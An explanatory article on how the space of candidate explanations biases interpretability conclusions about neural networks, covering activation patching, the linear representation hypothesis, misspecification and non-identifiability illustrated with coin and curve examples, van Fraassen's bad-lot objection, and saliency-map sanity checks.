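# How the choice of candidate explanations biases conclusions about AI behavior

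## What an explanation method searches through

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of several language models with random numbers. They then ran an automated pipeline that finds recurring patterns in a network's internal numbers and describes each one in English. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the descriptions matched the randomized network's patterns about as well as they matched the trained network's.

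A network with random weights has learned nothing, so those descriptions can't describe what it learned. The pipeline produces descriptions whether or not there is anything learned to describe. Every interpretability method works this way to some degree. Researchers decide beforehand what form an explanation may take, and the method returns the best-fitting explanation of that form, even if none fits for the right reasons. A method's hypothesis space is the set of explanations it can return.

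### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it converts the list at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same from one prompt to the next. The network's activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular prompt into an output.

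Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), whose individual units are called neurons. Attention heads move information between positions, so information computed at the word "Mary" can reach the end of the sentence. The MLP processes one position at a time, and researchers attribute much of the network's factual recall to these MLPs.

Heads and MLP layers both read from a shared running total, the residual stream, and add their results to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, ignoring a rescaling step, the stream after any layer equals the original token's numbers plus everything the heads and MLP layers have added so far. A researcher can therefore delete or swap one term of the sum and let the rest of the network run.

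### A task to practise on

Many experiments on language models use a small grammatical task called indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small performs this task. GPT-2 small is an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 generated sentences, it preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two names' logits was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

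IOI is attractive to study because a person can write down an algorithm for it in a minute: list the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. That doesn't tell us whether GPT-2 small does anything similar, a question researchers have since investigated with several methods.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation tests what a part of a model does by removing it and seeing what breaks. The simplest version replaces the part's output with zeros, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, perhaps because later parts rely on receiving a typical nonzero value. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. For IOI, they averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. That average keeps what the reference sentences share, such as where a name goes, and loses what varies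 between them, such as which name it is. It also loses the fact that one name occurs twice in an IOI sentence, because no name repeats in the reference sentences. The information that mean ablation removes therefore depends on the reference prompts.

Even so, ablating part of a model disrupts many kinds of information at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations carry the information that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Deleting part of the model may harm the answer by disrupting any of these.

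Activation patching isolates one of them. It replaces an activation from one run with its value from a run on another input, and some authors call it an interchange intervention. In the version that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe, it goes like this:

1. Run the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. The answer is "Paris".
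2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output. The answer is "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one part, say a single attention head, with the saved value from the Eiffel Tower run. Everything downstream of that head computes on from the new value.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Take the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" in each run, and compute (patched run − Colosseum run) / (Eiffel Tower run − Colosseum run). A result of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it brought "Paris" back completely.
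5. Repeat for every other part of interest.

Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark stands, so the swap tests only for information about which landmark it is. To find where the network represents the prompt's language, one would patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

A high score shows that the activation was enough, in that context, to change the answer. A low score is harder to interpret. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information is elsewhere, but Heimersheim and Nanda give a reason for caution. Suppose that part C produces "Paris" only when parts A and B both signal the Eiffel Tower. Patching A alone from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes nothing, because B still signals the Colosseum, so A looks irrelevant. Patching A in the other direction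 shows that it matters, because C needs both signals. If C needs only one of the two signals, patching from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run identifies both A and B, while patching in the other direction identifies neither.

The way a researcher constructs the second prompt matters too. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the landmark's name with adding random noise to the numbers that encode it. Noise produced a clear peak at the MLP layers around layer 16, pointing to them as the place where factual recall happens, but the peak was barely there with swapped names. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped names. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states it never reaches on ordinary text, and they recommend the swap, though they do not call the taller peak an illusion.

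### The linear representation hypothesis

Patching a whole head or layer treats the network's components as the units of explanation. Researchers often want to know where the network encodes a concept, such as plural nouns or positive sentiment. Individual neurons are poor candidates because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, that a network encodes concepts as directions, or more generally linear subspaces, in its activation space.

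A list of a thousand activations is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a recipe for changing all thousand numbers in fixed proportions. On the hypothesis, the activations h are roughly a weighted sum,

h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

where each f is the direction for one concept and each a says how strongly that concept is present. If this holds, life is easy. To measure a concept, project the activations onto its direction. To strengthen it, add more of the direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, find that a substantial share of the papers invoking the hypothesis use it in just this way, as a licence for linear tools, without testing it.

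The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every concept has its own direction, looks wrong. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it almost certainly false for transformer language models. Some models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a circle still lies in a two-dimensional plane, so this example doesn't contradict the version of the hypothesis that allows subspaces. The weak form, that at least some concepts have directions, has plenty of support, but evidence for one concept in one model is little reason to expect the same for other concepts or models.

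Yao and colleagues add that "linear" covers several different claims. One is that a direction can be used to read a concept from the network's activations. Another is that adding a direction to the activations changes the network's behavior. Both directions may be lists of a thousand numbers, but evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the other.

A failed search for a direction also proves little, because the search may have used the wrong concepts. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear readouts of whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75% of the time, which could have been mistaken for evidence of a nonlinear encoding. When researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%, so the linear assumption had been right.

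### Queries, hypothesis space and error measure

The linear representation hypothesis is one restriction on what an explanation may look like, and other methods impose other restrictions. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, offer a common description for all of them. (The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which standard brain-scan analysis found regions of a dead salmon that seemed to respond to photographs of people.) On their account, an explanation is a simplified stand-in for the network, and its job is to answer questions about the network correctly. Anyone using an interpretability method makes three choices, knowingly or not:

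- The distribution of queries. A query is a question about the network that an explanation must answer, such as what the network outputs on a given prompt, or what it would output if one head's activation came from another run. The distribution fixes which queries count and how heavily.
- The hypothesis space, which may contain importance scores, directions, subsets of the network's parts, sentences, or something else.
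- The error measure, a rule for scoring how far the explanation's answer lies from the true one.

Together these give every candidate explanation e an average error, or risk:

L(e) = E[ D( q(network), S_e(q) ) ]

Here q is a query, and q(network) is its true answer, which researchers get by running the network, with an intervention if the query calls for one. S_e(q) is the answer that explanation e predicts. D measures the gap between the two answers, and E averages that gap over queries drawn from the chosen distribution. The method searches for the e with the lowest L. That lowest L is the residual error, and if it is large, no explanation in the hypothesis space describes the network well.

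Suppose the candidate is "this one head carries the identity of the landmark". It predicts that patching that head turns "Rome" into "Paris" and that patching any other head leaves "Rome" in place. A researcher tries 100 patches and finds 12 wrong predictions, so L is 0.12. The remaining 0.88 is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs in which the network's output matches the prediction. But if most of the 100 patches hit heads that do nothing, the candidate "no head matters" would also score well, and only a different choice of queries would distinguish the two.

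Méloux and colleagues hold that a set of choices can be correct only relative to a purpose, but that once someone has made the choices, which explanation has the lowest error is a fact about the network. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the image of carving a thing at its joints, which suggests that a network has natural parts to discover. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a single true decomposition exists. They argue that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention, just as biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without deciding which is the real level. This dispute matters less in practice than it seems to, because, as Méloux and colleagues reply, someone who believes in one true algorithm still needs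 evidence that singles it out from its rivals, and that evidence consists of answers to queries.

Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish two approaches whose hypothesis spaces differ greatly. In reverse engineering, researchers first break the network into parts and then search for a description of each part. In concept-based work, they start with a list of concepts and search for the part that matches each one, so they can't find a concept that isn't on the list.

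Méloux and colleagues sort most of the common methods by the three choices, and the rest fit the same columns.

| Method | Hypothesis space | Typical query | Error measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | One importance score per word or pixel, which add up to the output | How does the output change when parts of this input change? | Gap between the network's output and the sum of the scores |
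| Probe (a small classifier trained on activations) | Linear or other simple classifiers | Which label goes with these activations? | Classification error |
| Sparse autoencoder (a model trained to rebuild activations from a few active features) | Large dictionaries of directions, with few in use at a time | What are the activations at this layer for this text? | Reconstruction error |
| Activation patching | One importance score per part of the network | How does the output change when this part's activation comes from another run? | Gap between predicted and measured effect |
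| Circuit discovery | Subsets of the network's parts and connections | What is the output after ablation of everything outside the subset? | Distance between the two output distributions |
| Causal abstraction (matching the network to a simpler algorithm) | Alignment maps, which translate activations into the algorithm's variables | What is the output after an interchange intervention? | Share of wrong predictions |
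| Weight editing | Changes to the weights of chosen layers | What does the edited network output on prompts about the target fact? | Share of prompts without the intended answer |
| Written description | Sentences in ordinary language | On which words is this neuron or feature active? | Share of words misjudged from the sentence alone |

The queries for probes and sparse autoencoders concern a network running without interventions. A probe can therefore score perfectly on information that the network represents but never uses. The queries for patching, circuit discovery and causal abstraction involve interventions, so they are harder to answer correctly by accident.

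### Faithful, plausible and useful explanations

None of the error measures in the table captures how convincing an explanation is to its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on keeping this separate from accuracy. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it describes the computation the network actually performs. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful, and they worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-sounding reason that had nothing to do with the prediction.

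An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly behind each of its answers, but actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though no highlight reflects how the system reached its answer. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Neither is approval from human judges, who would not need the explanation if they already knew how the network worked.

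Jacovi and Goldberg also think strict faithfulness is unattainable. An explanation simpler than the network leaves something out, so it will be wrong on some input, and proving this for one method after another achieves little. They want to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, which may differ between tasks and kinds of input. The risk L(e) is one such measure, but it covers only the queries it averages over. An explanation can score well on those and still misdescribe the computation, which researchers call an interpretability illusion. In the experiment by Heap and colleagues, the queries concerned where in a text each pattern was active. An English description can correctly predict those places whether the pattern came from training or from a random number generator.

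## How a limited or oversized hypothesis space picks a wrong explanation

A search for the best explanation can return a wrong one even if every measurement is accurate. The hypothesis space may contain no good explanation, or so many candidates that a bad one fits by luck. It may also contain several that fit equally well, so we can't tell from the evidence which is right. Statisticians and philosophers of science studied these problems long before anyone tried to explain a neural network, and the simplest examples involve coins.

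### When no candidate is right

Suppose that a coin is fair, so the true chance of heads is 0.5. A researcher considers only two candidates, 0.4 and 0.7, and thinks them equally likely at the start. The researcher tosses the coin 100 times and gets 50 heads. To get the odds between the candidates, divide the probability of that result under one by its probability under the other:

(0.4⁵⁰ × 0.6⁵⁰) / (0.7⁵⁰ × 0.3⁵⁰) = (0.24 / 0.21)⁵⁰ ≈ 794

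The researcher is now 99.9% sure that the chance of heads is 0.4, which is false. More tosses would make the researcher even more confident in this wrong answer. With 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds in favor of 0.4 would be about 10²⁹ to 1.

The arithmetic is correct, and 50 heads in 100 tosses are strong evidence that 0.4 is a better guess than 0.7. The calculation gives near-certainty about 0.4 because the probabilities of the two candidates must add up to 1. If 0.5 were a third candidate, the same tosses would favor it over 0.4 by nearly 8 to 1, and the probability of 0.4 would fall to about 11%.

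This is misspecification, and statisticians know in general where it leads. The researcher was doing Bayesian learning, which gives each candidate a starting probability and updates it as evidence comes in. What matters in the long run is each candidate's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For a coin with true chance p and a candidate q, it is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is the average evidence per toss, on a logarithmic scale, for the truth over the candidate. It comes to 0.0204 for 0.4 and 0.0872 for 0.7. The gap of 0.0668 per toss adds up to 6.68 over 100 tosses, and 6.68 is the logarithm of 794. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that, under certain conditions, a learner whose candidates exclude the truth ends up putting nearly all the probability close to the candidates with the smallest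 divergence.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that when several candidates are equally close to the truth, and none is closer, the probability can keep shifting among them without ever settling. Suppose a researcher tosses a fair coin 100 times and considers only 0.4 and 0.6 as the chance of heads. The odds are about 58 to 1 for 0.6 if 55 tosses come up heads, and 58 to 1 for 0.4 if 45 do. Both are ordinary results for a fair coin, so two careful researchers could each be nearly certain and contradict each other. More tosses would not reconcile them, because the odds tend to become more extreme while still switching from one candidate to the other from time to time.

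The researcher could notice the problem by checking how well the favored hypothesis fits the data, as well as whether it fits better than the alternative. A coin with a 0.4 chance of heads gives 50 or more heads in 100 tosses about 3% of the time, so that result would be suspicious. The chance of 500 or more heads in 1,000 tosses is about one in ten billion. The tosses that strongly favor 0.4 over 0.7 also rule out 0.4, but the odds between the two don't show this.

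In interpretability, the corresponding check is the residual error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting it with every explanation, and suggests treating the dispute over the linear representation hypothesis as a question of how much error the best linear explanation leaves. Researchers can also question the kind of candidate they search through. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis itself. Their example comes from the prefrontal cortex, where neuroscientists could still tell from neural activity which task an animal was doing after excluding every neuron that responded selectively to it. A search through single neurons would have found the most selective ones and missed that the other neurons, taken together, also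 carried the information.

### When candidates outnumber the tests

The obvious response to misspecification is to add candidates, but past some point this creates the opposite problem. Take a million candidates, all wrong, and put each through 20 yes/no tests. Each candidate passes each test with a chance of one half, independently of everything else. A particular candidate passes all 20 with a chance of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The chance that at least one of them does is

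1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁰)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.61.

So a search through these candidates will find one with a perfect score about 61% of the time, although none of them is right. If the researcher had named a single candidate beforehand and it had passed all 20 tests, luck would have been a very poor explanation. The score is the same in both cases, but it is weaker evidence when more candidates had a chance to achieve it. Ten more tests would cut the 61% to about 0.1%, and searching a thousand times as many candidates would bring it back to 61%.

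Interpretability searches can be far larger than this. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so anyone looking for the subset of heads behind a behavior has 2¹⁴⁴ candidates, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Two subsets that differ by one head will often behave alike, so the candidates are not independent and the calculation for the million candidates doesn't carry over directly. Even so, a good score from a search that size needs to be compared with the score the same search would reach where there is nothing to find.

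The hypothesis space can also be larger than it looks. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, borrow the term "researcher degrees of freedom" from psychology for the choices researchers make during a study, such as which examples to show and which measures to combine. Five such yes/no choices make 32 possible analyses. If each analysis had a 5% chance of a false positive and they were independent, at least one would give a false positive about 81% of the time. Leavitt and Morcos also criticize interpretability papers for often not stating what outcome would count against their hypothesis, which lets a researcher keep changing the analysis until a result supports it.

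### When several candidates fit equally well

More tests rule out candidate explanations that pass by luck, but some wrong explanations would pass any number of tests of the same kind. This problem is called non-identifiability, and it has two sources.

In underspecification, many candidates fit the same observations and differ only where nobody has looked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with curves drawn through data points. Suppose that the points are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The line y = x goes through all of them, but so does

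y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any number c, because the added term is zero at each point. At x = 4 these curves predict 4 + 6c, which can be anything. Measuring a fourth point at (4, 4) eliminates every curve of this form except the straight line, but multiplying the added term by (x − 4) produces a new infinite family. No finite set of points ever leaves a single curve.

A behavior is overdetermined when the system has several pathways that can each produce it alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a very small network that takes an input of 0 or 1 and copies it to two internal nodes, A and B. The network outputs 1 if either node is 1, so its output always equals its input. The candidate explanations are circuits, and the researcher tests each circuit by setting every node outside it to 0.

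If the only query is what the network outputs for each input, three circuits match it perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, since it rules out the one with both nodes and doesn't distinguish between the other two, which are mirror images. If A is set to 1 and B is left as it was, the network outputs 1 for every input. The circuit with B alone doesn't include A, so it still predicts 0 when the input is 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes, which the preference for small circuits ruled out, gives the right output for every query.

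The two sources need different remedies. Assuming that the relation is a straight line rules out the surplus curves, because it fixes the values between and beyond the points. But if the true relation bends after x = 3, the researcher is back to misspecification. Narrowing the space doesn't help with circuits A and B, because both describe real pathways in the network, and a rule that kept only one would hide the other. The researcher instead needs a query on which the candidates disagree, which usually means a more targeted intervention. As long as some candidate answers every query exactly, adding queries can shrink the set of perfect candidates but never enlarge it.

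Finding the right query is harder in a real network, where a backup pathway may operate only on some inputs. Hu and colleagues note that after researchers ablate attention heads in a language model, later parts of the model partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. A small effect from ablation may therefore mean either that the head does little or that later parts of the model compensated for its loss.

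They also describe an experiment on mice that shows what richer queries can achieve. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has planned, neurons in both halves of its motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. Each half might maintain this activity independently, the two halves might keep duplicate copies, or each might need the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but recovered quickly once the silencing stopped. When they silenced both halves, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. So either half can maintain the plan, and the connection between them lets an undisturbed half restore the other. The results from recordings alone, or from silencing only one side, would have been consistent with more than one of these explanations.

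### Sampling error and mistaken claims

Non-identifiability is easy to confuse with sampling error, in which an answer is off because the researcher collected too little data or had an unlucky sample. A fair coin can give 7 heads in 10 tosses, and more tosses will correct the impression that it is biased. But if the researcher considers only 0.4 and 0.7 as possible probabilities of heads, more tosses can't lead to the right answer, because 0.5 is not a candidate. Similarly, when many curves pass through a set of points on a line, more points on that line won't single out one curve. If two runs of a method with different random seeds return different explanations, either problem may be responsible, but averaging over more runs makes sense only for sampling error. For non-identifiability, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the equally good explanations instead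 of only the one the method returned.

Another mistake is to measure one thing and claim another. The same paper illustrates this, along with sampling error, using BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomized. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and checked many summaries of its activations for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, as expected with so many checks, and the researchers expect a standard correction for the number of comparisons to remove them. They also trained a probe on the activations, and it predicted sentiment better than chance. That result may be real, because even random weights pass on some information about which words are in the sentence. It supports the claim that sentiment can be read from the activations, but not the claim that the network works sentiment out, which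 nobody had measured.

### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers have argued about misspecification in a more general form. Much everyday and scientific reasoning looks like inference to the best explanation, where someone compares the available explanations and believes the best one. In his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*, Bas van Fraassen attacked this as a rule of reasoning. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) reconstructs it, goes roughly like this:

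1. The rule says that, given some evidence and a list of candidate explanations, one should infer that the best candidate is true.
2. The list contains only explanations that people have thought of.
3. Being the best on the list means only being better than the others on it.
4. The rule is therefore reliable only if the best possible explanation is usually on the list.
5. This would require people to be somehow predisposed to think of the best explanation, and there is little reason to assume that they are.

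The best candidate explanation may only be "the best of a bad lot". Dellsén adapts an example from van Fraassen in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*. Someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and cheese keeps disappearing. The candidates are an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these, but anyone who has thought of a mouse will see that it is almost certainly false.

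*A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, stresses that the burden is on whoever uses the rule to have some reason to think the truth is on the list. The argument is not that the truth is probably missing from it.

Adding "none of the above" would make the list complete, but this candidate makes no definite predictions, so it is unclear how to rank it. For the coin, we can get around this by spreading belief evenly over every chance of heads from 0 to 1. "Some other value" then predicts the 50 heads about as well as 0.4 does. Doing the same for a neural network would require a comparable list of everything it might be doing, which nobody has.

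The best-known reply appeals to background knowledge. Stathis Psillos argued that what scientists already know rules out most candidate hypotheses, which makes it likelier that the truth is among those left. Peter Lipton went further, starting from van Fraassen's concession that scientists can rank the theories they have. Lipton thought they could do this reliably only if their background theories were roughly true. Since those theories came from earlier rounds of the same process, he concluded that the process must tend to produce roughly true candidates.

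Ladyman and colleagues object that Psillos's reply is circular, because the usual reasons for believing the background theories are themselves inferences to the best explanation. Dellsén finds that in Lipton's version, ranking theories reliably could mean either following the evidence or putting the truer theory first. Scientists can do the first even with false background theories, since evidence can mislead, but they often can't do the second. For example, until about the 1950s the evidence arguably favored fixed continents over continental drift, so geologists who ranked fixed continents first were reasoning well but were wrong.

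Background knowledge may help more in explaining neural networks than in explaining continents, because people designed the architecture. Researchers know from the design that information moves between positions in a transformer through attention heads. This shortens the list of possible explanations but leaves open what the trained weights do, which is what the explanations are meant to describe.

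Jonah Schupbach replies that the rule isn't to blame for a bad list of explanations, just as logic isn't to blame when someone reasons from false premises. Dellsén points out that this comparison fails because the premises in the mouse example are true. There was scratching, and the prank was the best explanation on the list.

The objection has less force against more cautious versions of the rule. One version requires the best candidate to also be good enough in its own right. Philosophers have no agreed standard for "good enough", though low residual error is a natural candidate in interpretability. That standard would also need a limit on the size of the search, because a large enough hypothesis space can produce a low error by chance. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, requires the reasoner to have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations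 before drawing any conclusion, so the inference can only come late in an inquiry. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, denies that justification comes from comparing rival explanations.

Theo Kuipers proposed another version, in which we conclude only that the winner is closer to the truth than its rivals on the list. The objection does not apply to this conclusion. In the coin example, 0.4 is closer to 0.5 than 0.7 is, and 794 to 1 is a fair measure of how strongly the tosses support 0.4 over 0.7. Likewise, an interpretability researcher can safely say that one circuit predicts patching results better than another, but needs a further argument to say that the network works the way the better circuit describes.

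### Explanations nobody has thought of

Van Fraassen's argument leaves it open how often the lot is bad. The philosopher Kyle Stanford, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on underdetermination, thinks that the history of science gives an answer. His argument runs as follows:

1. A theory is in trouble if some fundamentally different theory fits the evidence available now about equally well. It doesn't matter if later evidence could separate them, provided that a new rival of this kind exists each time scientists decide what to believe.
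2. In the past this happened again and again. The evidence that supported Aristotle's mechanics also supported Descartes's, and the evidence for Descartes's also supported Newton's.
3. Scientists hadn't considered these later theories and rejected them. They had failed to think of them.
4. Present-day scientists are probably in the same position.

Stanford infers from history that today's best theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has conceived, though he grants that history can't make this certain. He appeals to history to improve on older arguments that relied only on the possibility of rivals. Philip Kitcher had responded to those arguments by asking for an actual rival and promising to consider it.

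Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, replies that how likely a theory is to have unconceived rivals depends on how its scientific community is organized and how long the theory has been around. Failing to find a rival is stronger evidence that none exists when many people have looked for a long time. Most explanations of particular neural networks do badly by this standard, because they are a few years old at most and often only the people who proposed them have looked for an alternative.

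## Importance scores for inputs

Importance scores are among the oldest ways to explain what a neural network does, so researchers have had more time to find their faults. Given a model and one input, such as a photograph or a loan application, these methods assign a number to each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or an entry on a form. A large positive number is supposed to mean that the part pushed the output up. This approach is called feature attribution, and a picture of the scores for an image is called a saliency map.

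The hypothesis space contains only lists of numbers, one per part of the input, so it excludes explanations such as "these two words matter only together".

### Four ways to compute a score

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one part of the input changes slightly. It can mislead because it doesn't measure the effect of larger changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model with a single input x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x seems not to matter, although the output would be 0 if x were 0.

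Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each part has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance from the baseline, which is 2, gives x a score of 1, equal to the change in the output. Integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

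LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) doesn't use gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, delete random words from a text, or grey out random patches of an image, and record the model's output for each altered version. They then fit a simple model g to those outputs, giving more weight to versions close to the original:

explanation = the g that minimizes Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

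Here z is an altered version of the input x, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of x remain. D measures the distance between x and z, σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance, and Ω(g) penalizes complicated explanations. The explanation g is usually linear, and its coefficients are the scores.

LIME can reveal real problems. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on held-out posts. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

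Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the parts of the input as players and the model's output as the payoff, and call the result SHAP. Let v(S) be the output when only the parts in the set S are present. With M parts in total, the score of part i is

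φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In other words, add the parts one at a time, note how much the output changes when part i arrives, and average this over all possible orders.

Lundberg and Lee prove that among additive scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores, plus a constant for the case where every part is absent, must add up to the output. Absent parts must score zero. If a model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that part's score must not fall.

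However, the proof assumes that v is given. Most models can't run with half of their inputs missing, so someone has to decide what to put in the gaps, such as zeros or typical values from the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the Shapley solution is unique only once v is fixed, and that the choice of v meaningfully affects the scores.

### Different models with the same scores

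Two models each take two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The first computes x₁ AND x₂, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the second computes their average. We want to explain each model's output at (1, 1), setting absent inputs to 0.

| Inputs present | x₁ AND x₂ | Average of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the AND model, x₁ adds nothing to the output if it is included first and adds 1 if it is included second, so its Shapley value is ½. In the averaging model, it adds 0.5 either way, so its Shapley value is also ½. The same holds for x₂. Although the scores are identical, removing one input reduces the first model's output to 0 and the second's to 0.5. A third model, x₁ OR x₂, also gives both inputs scores of ½, but removing one input doesn't change its output.

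This is a small example of misspecification. The scores describe a model in which each input contributes separately. That model describes the average exactly, but no choice of scores would make it describe AND exactly.

The residual error of a linear fit would distinguish AND from the average. Suppose we fit a linear model to all four rows of the table, LIME-style, with equal weights and a constant term. The best fit to AND is ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ¼, which is wrong by ¼ in every row. The best fit to the average has the same two coefficients and no error. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of this error along with the scores. They also concede that no such fit can explain some behavior. For example, no list of important patches will explain why a model labels sepia photographs as retro.

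### Randomizing the network

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several kinds of map with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained network, but its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. The researchers therefore devised two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

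In the first test, the researchers replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognize objects in photographs, with random numbers. They did this in 17 stages, starting at the output and working down to the input, and compared the new saliency map with the original at each stage. They ran the same test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

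In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't explain how images relate to their labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which scores coarse regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. Training the network on shuffled labels changed the maps somewhat, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM's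 scores by those of guided backpropagation, also failed.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. When they ignored the scores' signs, the maps remained similar to the originals, and a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers. The method multiplies an averaged gradient by the input's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero whatever the network does. A white digit on a black background will therefore show up in the map even if the gradients are noise.

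Critics have since objected to the metric, the choice of task and the order of randomization.

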